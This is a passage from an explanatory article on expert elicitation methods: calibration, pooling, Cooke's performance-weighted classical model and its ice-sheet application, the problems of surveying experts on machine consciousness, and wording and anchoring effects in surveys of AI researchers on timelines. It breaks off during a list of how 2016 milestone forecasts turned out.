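# Expert surveys on contested empirical and philosophical questions: design, known biases and the case of machine consciousness

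## What expert elicitation is, and why contested questions are harder

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities, from specialists on a question that the available data cannot settle. Government agencies and researchers have used it to estimate the health effects of air pollution, the risk of nuclear accidents and the course of climate change. More recently, researchers have begun to survey experts on whether computer systems could be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) compared what AI researchers and the public believe about this question. Such a survey can produce a percentage that looks like an estimate of nuclear accident risk, but whether it can be interpreted the same way depends on how elicitation works and what it requires.

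Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, use the term "expert elicitation" only for a formal, documented procedure, as opposed to asking one specialist for a best guess or informally surveying colleagues. The organisers define the questions, pilot the procedure, train the experts in stating probabilities, interview them, give them feedback and document the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), also requires that the experts receive a shared summary of the evidence. The experts explain their reasoning as well as giving numbers, so a reader can check whether the reasoning supports the numbers.

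An opinion poll measures how common a view is in some population, so it needs a representative sample. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes the goal of elicitation as learning the range of responsible judgments in a field, which means picking people from every major school of thought, including the small ones. Many expert surveys combine the two methods by sampling respondents as a poll does and then asking for probabilities. A result of "25%" from such a survey could mean that a quarter of the respondents believe a claim, or that the typical respondent gives it one chance in four. Neither is the probability that the claim is true. EPA repeats a warning from the climate researcher David Keith that the share of experts holding a view is not proportional to its chance of being right.

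A forecast is a claim about the future that later events will prove right or wrong, and a computer model or a crowd of amateurs can produce one. Elicitation often produces forecasts, but it can also concern a present fact, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. A consensus statement is a text that a group agrees to sign. Reaching agreement tends to remove minority views, which separate interviews preserve.

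Elicitation also adds no new evidence. It records the state of knowledge at one moment, and the experts may answer differently once they learn more.

### Origins

Expert elicitation developed partly at RAND, a research institute founded in 1948 to advise the US Air Force. In a 1951 study, RAND sent seven experts a questionnaire asking how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States irreparably. One expert answered 167 and another more than twice that, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

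In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND added the feature that came to define the Delphi method, which they later described in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Each participant answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers summarise the answers, send the summary back without names, and invite everyone to answer again. After the last round, they take a statistical summary, often the median, as the group's answer. Anonymity is meant to keep the most talkative or most senior person from swaying the others.

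Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback by asking university students almanac-style questions to which the experimenters knew the answers. Fourteen groups gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, discussion made the group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, noted that opinions also usually converge over successive rounds. But a group can converge on a wrong answer, and Dalkey could check whether estimates had improved only because he knew the right answers.

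Formal probability elicitation developed from the decision theory of the 1950s, alongside Delphi. Colson and Cooke date the first attempt to standardise it to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That study found large differences among the experts, and researchers have worked since then on how to check expert judgments and how to combine them.

### Credence, calibration and pooling

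A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 70% in rain tomorrow thinks rain is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which seven of ten balls are red. Stating a number helps reveal disagreement because people can use the same word for very different probabilities. Morgan asked members of an EPA scientific advisory committee what probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability that a member would call "likely" varied by a factor of about ten thousand, and one member's "likely" could overlap with another's "not likely".

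People are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often their claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability should be true. Most people tend to be poorly calibrated. In 21 studies that Morgan summarises, participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside those ranges 2% of the time, but EPA puts the actual figures at between 5% and 55%. O'Hagan (2019) points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that some of the gap may be an artefact, since researchers may pick quantities with surprising values.

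Good calibration is not enough to make an expert useful. If half the statements on a list are true, a person who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones are true. Measuring calibration also requires a series of questions with known answers, so some organisers test their experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

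Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The choice of formula can matter a great deal when the answers are skewed. Suppose seven experts give these probabilities for some event:

1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 85%

The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 22%. The logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, gives about 9%. A journalist could write "experts see a 5% chance" or "experts see a 22% chance" about the same seven people. The mean depends heavily on the two highest answers, so it can make a minority's alarm look widely shared. If the expert at 85% came down to 50%, the mean would fall to 17%, but the median would not change. The median can hide the minority's alarm, because it would still be 5% if the top three experts all went up to 99%.

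There is no neutral way to combine the experts' answers. O'Hagan cites a proof that no fixed pooling formula can meet two reasonable consistency requirements at once, and suggests asking whose probability a pooled result is. In the example, nobody believes the pooled figure of 22%. EPA reports a review of the evidence in which simple averages performed quite well, but performance was measured against answers that eventually became known. Morgan generally prefers to show the experts' answers side by side, especially when the experts rely on very different models of how the world works.

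### Three kinds of question

How much of this machinery an organiser can use depends on when anyone will learn the answer, if ever.

The answers to some questions soon become known. For example, O'Hagan has asked people on training courses how many medals China will win at the next summer Olympics. Once the games are over, anyone can score the answers, and the respondents can learn from their mistakes.

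Other questions, such as the sea level in 2100, can't be checked until later, but it is already clear what would make an estimate right. EPA checks for this clarity with its Clairvoyance Test, which asks whether an all-knowing being could answer the question without having to ask what it means. "How much lead is in the soil at my home?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know how deep to look, whether paved ground counts and whether to include moisture in the weight. The question passes after a few such clarifications. EPA also wants the quantity to be measurable, at least in principle. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal target for elicitation, because it is measurable in theory but not in practice. Experts can start from its toxicity in other animals, and organisers can test them on related questions that already have answers.

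Then there are questions with no agreed test, and machine consciousness is one of them.

Consciousness here means subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) explains the idea by example. The sting of a pinch on the back of your hand, a tune hummed silently and a memory of being thirsty all have a felt quality. Your knowledge that pomegranates are red has none while you are not thinking about pomegranates, and neither does the visual processing that works out an object's shape. Being conscious in this sense is different from being intelligent, awake or able to talk about oneself. *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed experts on "digital minds", meaning any computer systems with a capacity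 for subjective experience, also explained such experience through standard cases such as pleasure and pain.

The definition is clear enough for discussion, but it does not provide a way to measure consciousness, and Schwitzgebel finds no consensus on any measure that would definitively show whether a system is conscious. The question "Is this machine conscious?" may also fail the Clairvoyance Test. A clairvoyant could answer yes or no if every system is either conscious or not, but whether consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does, is disputed. If it does, the question may have no yes-or-no answer.

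Colson and Cooke also say that elicitation is inappropriate in a field without relevant expertise and related measurements, such as the behaviour of a god. The case of machine consciousness is slightly better, because some related measurements exist for humans. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response, which is complex in a waking person and simple in deep, dreamless sleep. They trust measurements of this kind because the results agree with what people say about their own experience. It is much less clear what measurements of a language model could be checked against, since the model has learned from human writing how people describe their experiences.

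### Why disputed theory is worse than missing data

When Dalkey listed the ways in which an analyst's information can fall short, he called a deficient theory more serious than deficient data. Consciousness research shows why. These are some of the main positions:

- Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a system selects it, amplifies it and broadcasts it to many otherwise separate processes.
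- Higher-order theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the system also represents or monitors that state.
- Integrated information theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system, and not with any computation that the system performs.
- Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.
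- Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things, which running a program would not reproduce.

*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, describes a 2022 public debate between proponents of several theories. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme defends recurrent processing theory, on which signals looping back and forth within the brain's visual areas are enough for a conscious sensation. When such loops occur but the information has not yet spread more widely, Lamme calls the state conscious, while a global workspace theorist might call it pre-conscious and a higher-order theorist might call it unconscious. All three could accept the same recording of brain activity. Lamme said that the debate becomes "almost a matter of taste", depending on which criterion one uses to define consciousness. The paper also cites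 a finding that the methods chosen for an experiment predict which theory it will support, whatever the result.

Suppose two experts each have a credence of 20% that a certain AI system is conscious, which is odds of 1 to 4. Engineers then find that the system broadcasts information internally in the way global workspace theory describes. The first expert accepts that theory and thinks the finding is four times as likely if the system is conscious as if it is not, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, a credence of 50%. The second expert is a biological naturalist who thinks the finding is equally likely either way, and stays at 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same fact, and they now disagree by 30 points. If the experts lacked only data, they would agree in advance on how far each possible result should move them.

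Elicitation is still possible when experts disagree about theory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the existence of several models that fit the data among the reasons to consider it. Morgan describes a study in which health experts judged the relative likelihood of rival biological models of how formaldehyde causes cancer. Organisers could likewise ask for a credence in each theory of consciousness, and then for the probability that a given system is conscious if that theory is true. The answers would at least show where a disagreement comes from. But the formaldehyde experts could agree on what a tumour is whichever model they favoured, while researchers on consciousness have no equally uncontested outcome against which to check their theories in a machine.

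That also makes errors of method harder to catch. If a survey on next year's inflation goes wrong, next year's inflation will show it. On machine consciousness no result will arrive to correct the survey, so the organisers have to look for distortions in the design and in the respondents:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number seen beforehand on the estimate a person then gives.
- A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or response format when the question is logically the same.
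- A prestige effect gives a view more weight because of the status of the person who holds it, beyond what that person's knowledge warrants.
- Selection bias arises when the people who are asked, or who answer, differ in their views from the group they stand for.
- Sparse expertise, a condition more than a bias, means that very few people, or none, command all the fields that a question involves.

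## Scoring experts on known answers: the ice-sheet study and Cooke's method

Nobody can check an estimate of the sea level in 2100 for decades, but organisers can test the experts who make it on facts about ice that are already known. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested ice-sheet specialists this way and gave more weight to those who did well. Their study is a good example of expert elicitation under favourable conditions, and it shows how much those conditions depend on finding suitable test questions.

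### The panel and its questions

Ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty in sea-level projections. Satellite records of them cover only about 25 years, and models still represent some important processes poorly.

Bamber and colleagues invited researchers who had published on the subject in roughly the past five years or had worked on the main international projects. They aimed for a mix of ages, genders and specialisms, and avoided taking several people from one research group. Thirteen experts met for two days in Washington in January 2018, and nine met for two days near London in February. Nine others declined or could not come. Two participants had misread the questions, so the organisers left out their answers, leaving a panel of 20.

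The experts judged snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They considered two scenarios, one where warming levels off at 2 °C in 2100 and another where it levels off at 5 °C. With four target years (2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300), that makes 72 quantities. The organisers specified temperatures rather than emissions so that the answers would not depend on how strongly the experts thought the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

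The experts also judged whether the processes would reach extremes together. For example, if Greenland's discharge exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, how likely is Greenland's runoff to exceed its own 95th percentile too? The probability is 5% if the two are unrelated, but it could be much higher if the same conditions drive both.

Finally, each expert answered 16 seed questions from glaciology.

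### How the scoring works

The mathematician Roger Cooke, who co-wrote the study, developed the scoring method with colleagues in the 1980s. It is called the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that data can support or undermine.

For every quantity, the expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first number, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's four intervals should contain, on average, 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values.

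Suppose that the actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The organisers measure the mismatch by multiplying each count by the natural logarithm of the count divided by its expected value, adding up the results and doubling the total:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Observed | 2 × observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 10.75 |
| Between the 5th and the 50th | 4.5 | 2 | −3.24 |
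| Between the 50th and the 95th | 4.5 | 2 | −3.24 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 10.75 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 15.0 |

If the expert's percentiles were right, this total would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging how large a mismatch chance can produce. A total of 15 or more would then come up only about twice in a thousand sets of ten questions. The expert's statistical accuracy score is that probability, 0.002. It is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, not the probability that this expert is well calibrated.

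The best possible pattern on ten questions is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into differences among the higher scores. In their example, two experts gave the same ranges on ten questions and differed only in four of their medians. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, only because those four medians happened to equal the true values, which changed the intervals those values were counted in. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. The method can distinguish an expert who scores 0.5 from one who scores 0.002, but not from one who scores 0.4.

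An expert could score well on accuracy with uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true values fell inside the expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the accuracy score would still be 0.55. The method therefore includes an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are. For each question, the organisers take an interval that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, and add a margin at both ends. They then compare the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the interval. The formula is the sum, over the four intervals between percentiles, of

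f × ln(f ÷ r)

where f is the probability that the expert gives to the interval (0.05 or 0.45) and r is the share of the whole range that the interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2. One who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

An expert's unadjusted weight is their accuracy score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose the expert in the table has an information score of 1.2, and a colleague with the 1, 4, 4, 1 pattern has one of 0.55. Their unadjusted weights are about 0.002 and 0.46, so the overconfident expert in the table would get about half a percent of the total weight. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of millions, so giving narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

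The organisers also set a cut-off, and experts whose accuracy falls below it get no weight. Experts who want as much weight as possible then do best in the long run by stating what they believe. The cut-off must be above zero for this to hold, but the mathematics does not determine its value, so organisers often try each possible value and keep the one that gives the pooled answer the highest score on the seed questions.

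The last step is to average the experts' whole probability distributions using the weights. Averaging their percentiles is simpler, but it can produce a range that the experts themselves consider very unlikely. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range from 5 to 6. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied to critics who had averaged the experts' percentiles from an earlier ice-sheet elicitation. They tried this method on 33 studies, and the averaged ranges failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level in 18 of them.

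Averaging experts' medians instead of pooling their distributions can also make a single best guess less accurate. In an example from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights.

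### The ice-sheet results

Accuracy scores on the ice-sheet panel ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.52. Bamber and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, which left eight experts with any weight, and two of them held 58% of the total. A higher cut-off would have given the best pooled score but kept only those two. The organisers chose the lower one to represent more of the panel, and this barely reduced the pooled score.

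| Warming by 2100 | Median ice-sheet contribution by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The most important finding is the long upper tail. Bamber and colleagues added melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater to the ice-sheet estimates, which brought the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 to more than two metres in the warmer scenario. That was more than twice the upper value in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report, according to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024). For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

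The weighting had little effect on the estimate for 2100 with 5 °C of warming. Giving the same eight experts equal weights would have raised the 95th percentile only from 170 to 179 cm (both figures leave out the ice sheets' existing rate of loss, which adds 8 cm). The choice of experts mattered more for distant dates. With the best-scoring cut-off for each workshop, the 95th percentile for 2300 was 7.5 metres from the American panel and 9.8 metres from the European one. The judgments about joint extremes also mattered, since treating the three ice sheets as independent would have cut the 95th percentile for 2300 from 9.7 to 8.2 metres.

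### Overconfidence

Low accuracy scores are normal in studies that use the classical model. Colson and Cooke collected 33 such studies from 2006 to 2015, in which 320 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. Only 87 experts (27%) scored above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert reached 0.05. By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies and 530 experts, and about three quarters of the experts still did not reach 0.05.

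An expert can get a low score by placing the medians badly or by giving ranges that are too wide or too narrow. Ranges that are too narrow seem to be the main problem. On the ice-sheet panel, the three experts whose answers to the seed questions were the least concentrated had the three highest accuracy scores. The expert with the most concentrated answers had an accuracy score of 0.000007. The pattern was similar in a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe. Of its nine experts, all with strong professional credentials, the one with the highest information score had the lowest accuracy score, about two in a billion.

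Two other protocols try to reduce overconfidence while experts are forming their estimates. One is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which O'Hagan helped to develop. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values before giving a central estimate, because people who start from a best guess tend to anchor on it and set their bounds too close to it. The experts then discuss their reasons and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

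In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts also give bounds before a best guess, and then state their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. After the discussion, they revise their answers privately and the organisers average the results. Private estimates are a sensible precaution, given Dalkey's results on face-to-face discussion. Asking for bounds first does not guarantee that a panel's bounds are wide enough, so the organisers again need seed questions to check.

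Whether experts answer in person may also matter. Almost all of the 33 studies were done in person. Experts in a large World Health Organization elicitation answered remotely and scored worse, though Colson and Cooke are not sure that distance was the reason. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping for replies when the aim is to quantify uncertainty.

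### Does weighting by performance help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights by scoring both pooled answers on accuracy times information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, or in 31 when an expert's weight could vary from question to question. This comparison favours performance weights, though, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the pooled answers.

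A fair test would use the true values of the target questions, but these almost never become known. Organisers later observed them in only two of 45 older studies, and in none of the 33. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and grading the pooled answer on the rest. Colson and Cooke used every possible split with 80% of the questions in the first group. With ten seed questions, that means 45 splits, each with two questions left for grading. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. In the larger collection, performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

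These wins come from narrower ranges, not better calibration. Across the 49 studies, the average accuracy score in cross-validation was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights won on the product of the accuracy and information scores because their information scores were much higher, about double in the earlier analysis. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range, which is a large gain for a small loss of accuracy. Still, someone building a sea wall might care more about whether the range contains the true value than about how narrow it is, and could reasonably prefer equal weights.

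Earlier results were mixed. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same procedure on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but they found no significant advantage when they expanded the analysis to 40.

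Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and the 2017 paper uses a coin example to show why. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have fitted the data equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled probability of tails is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the pooled probability of tails drops to 32%. This forecast is then scored against the tail that was removed. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse.

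The objection is sound but does not settle the matter. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the favourable analyses. An earlier ice-sheet elicitation was among the seven studies in which equal weights did better. The weights can also be unstable. When Cooke and colleagues split the 16 seed questions from the 2018 ice-sheet workshops into 13 for setting the weights and three for grading, there were 560 possible splits. Eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the general method but not any particular set of weights. That is a good reason to spread the weight over eight experts, as the ice-sheet study did, instead of two.

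They also tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences were noise, the resulting made-up experts should differ about as much as the real ones. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, when chance alone would produce two or three. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least across one set of seed questions. The shuffling cannot test the assumption that they are also better on the target questions.

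### Finding seed questions

That assumption is more plausible the more closely the seed questions resemble the target questions. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable as seeds. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their answers to these questions do not predict their performance in their own field.

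According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions require a prediction on the same subject as the target. For example, if an elicitation on vaccination rates takes place in November, an official report due in December can supply the answers. Questions about unpublished past data on the same subject are next best, along with predictions on a neighbouring subject. Questions about past data on a neighbouring subject are a last resort. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a full-day workshop, which is more than most studies have used.

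Seed questions can closely resemble the questions a study wants answered, as in a study of what Asian carp might do to Lake Erie. The seed questions in *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* covered the total weight of walleye per square kilometre of the lake in 2011 and the share of other fish in the diet of young yellow perch. An expert who judges these quantities well has shown much of the skill needed to predict how a new species would change the lake's food web.

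The ice-sheet study had a harder task, since glaciologists can be good at estimating existing measurements without being good at predicting conditions in 2300. The form of the question matters too. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who did well at stating percentiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. The ice-sheet panel made both kinds of judgment, but the organisers weighted the experts only by their performance on percentiles, and the judgments about dependence raised the final estimates by roughly 15%.

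Cooke's method is hard to apply to machine consciousness, partly because it is designed for quantities on a continuous scale, such as centimetres of sea level. Organisers have rarely used it for yes-or-no questions, which need a different accuracy score and many more seed questions for a reliable result.

An organiser could still write questions for consciousness researchers that have known answers. The researchers might predict the results of an unpublished experiment on brain activity under anaesthesia, or how well next year's AI systems will do on some test. Good answers would show that a researcher understands human brains or AI progress, but not whether that researcher is right about which features of a brain would also make a machine conscious. A global workspace theorist and a biological naturalist could make the same predictions about anaesthesia, receive the same weight, and still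 disagree about whether a language model is conscious.

The choice of questions would also influence whose opinion counted, since questions about brain recordings would favour neuroscientists and questions about software would favour engineers. Colson and Cooke warn that people in a field will reject the weights unless they accept the seed questions as a fair test of the relevant skill. A fair test for machine consciousness would have to include some machines that everyone agrees are conscious and some that everyone agrees are not, but there is no agreed example of a conscious machine.

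## Surveys of AI researchers on AI timelines: wording and anchoring

In the best-known expert surveys on artificial intelligence, researchers estimate when machines will outperform people. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of these surveys since 2016. Researchers get an email and spend about 15 minutes on an online form, without the workshops, training or seed questions used in the ice-sheet study. Grace's team randomly gave respondents different versions of the same questions, and the answers depended heavily on the version.

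### How the surveys work

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) responded. A 2022 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences received 738 responses (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2023 the team added four more publication venues, offered $50 for taking part, and received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, Grace mentions a fourth wave from 2024, with results "coming soon" as of October 2025.

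The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other questions cover particular tasks, such as folding laundry, and occupations, such as surgery. Each respondent sees a random selection.

For each event, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then averages the curves. When a newspaper reports that experts expect HLMI by 2047, that is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. The year in which an individual respondent's curve reaches 50% varies widely around that date.

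Some respondents also struggled with the format. In 2023, 206 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, as if an event could be 50% likely to have happened by 2033 but only 30% likely by 2043. The team discarded those answers. A trainer at a workshop could have caught the mistake and explained it.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate in how many years there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions use 50 years instead of 40, because of a typing error in 2016 that the team kept for consistency.) Both formats produce points on the same curve, so people with settled beliefs should give consistent answers.

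In the 2023 survey, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was worded. The group asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while the group asked how likely HLMI was by fixed years reached 50% only at 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two forecasts, 2040 and 2057.

The raw answers show the same gap without any curve fitting. The table's medians come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and, for 2023, from a reanalysis by the forecasting researcher Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The second column gives how many years one group said it would take to reach a 50% chance, and the third gives the probability the other group assigned to the same number of years.

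| Event and survey | Years until a 50% chance | Probability within that many years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace truck drivers (2016) | 10 | 50% |
| HLMI (2016) | 40 | 30% |
| HLMI (2023) | 20 | 30% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers (2016) | 50 | 10% |

The groups gave similar estimates for truck drivers, at least at the 50% mark, but very different ones for AI researchers. Companies were already testing self-driving vehicles in 2016, so respondents had some evidence on which to base an estimate for truck drivers. The format seems to affect answers most when respondents have the least evidence.

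One possible reason for the gap is that the fixed-probabilities format presupposes that the event will happen. A sceptic has to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, or type "never". In the fixed-years format, a sceptic can enter 0% for all three years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the results from the two.

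### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the event itself made a much bigger difference. Some respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Full automation arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

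If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI. The forecasts have it coming about 70 to 100 years later:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

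Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the team assigned the questions at random, and the gap is too large to have come from one group happening to be more optimistic.

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Fear of war or economic collapse could therefore have led respondents to forecast full automation later, but it can't explain much of the gap. The questions about single occupations also lacked the instruction, and in 2016 the median respondent still gave retail sales an even chance of being automated within 13.5 years. A more distant event does leave more time for a disaster, but respondents would add 69 years for this reason only if they considered a very long interruption likely.

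The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. In 2016, the median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for this last occupation and 90 years for full automation. Respondents seem to have based the second estimate on the first, which is reasonable, since all jobs can't be automatable before the hardest one is. Respondents who got the HLMI question had no such prompt and may not have thought about the hardest tasks. Their median estimate in 2016 was 40 years, ten years less than the other respondents' estimate for AI researchers alone.

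Respondents may also have read the two as different questions. The preprint of the 2023 results suggests that some may have taken full automation to include physical work or, despite the instructions, to require actual adoption. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes this passage in a debate with Connacher Murphy, a researcher at the institute. Murphy had already called the view that tasks and occupations amount to the same thing "reasonably disputed". For example, a job might require one machine to combine many skills, even if separate machines could already perform each task.

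That reading could explain some of the delay. It could explain all of it only if respondents believed that machines would beat people at every task, at lower cost, and then need seven more decades to do every job. If respondents instead took "every task" to mean something narrower, such as office work, their answers would be more consistent, but the headline number would be harder to use because 2047 would not be their date for HLMI as the survey defined it.

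The three published surveys all used the same question order and instructions, so they can't show whether these explanations are right. An organiser could test them by asking some people about full automation first, without the list of occupations, and by giving everyone the same assumption about disruption.

Readers mostly see only one of the two results. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for full automation. Adamczewski would rather merge the two questions, which with median pooling gives an even chance by 2073. Merging prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but 2073 falls between two results that may disagree because of the survey itself.

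### What happened to the forecasts

The date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Over the same two intervals, the date for full automation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier.

Changes in wording can't explain these shifts, since the questions stayed nearly identical. A change in the sample probably can't either, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had similar views to those from the four new venues. But the 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two formats in 2023, so the surveys are better evidence that researchers changed their minds than of when HLMI will arrive.

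Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable for the same reason. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 and found that the combined date by which they gave HLMI an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 survey reworded the definition of HLMI, so its results are not directly comparable.

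Forecasts also depend on which researchers the organisers reach. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

HLMI had not arrived by December 2026, which is no embarrassment to a forecast that gave it a 10% chance by 2025. The shorter-term milestones are a better test. In 2016, researchers expected 20 of 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years. Nobody appears to have scored the whole list, and some items are hard to judge, but several have clear outcomes:

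- Researchers expected AI to translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024. Language models reached that level for widely spoken languages at roughly that time.
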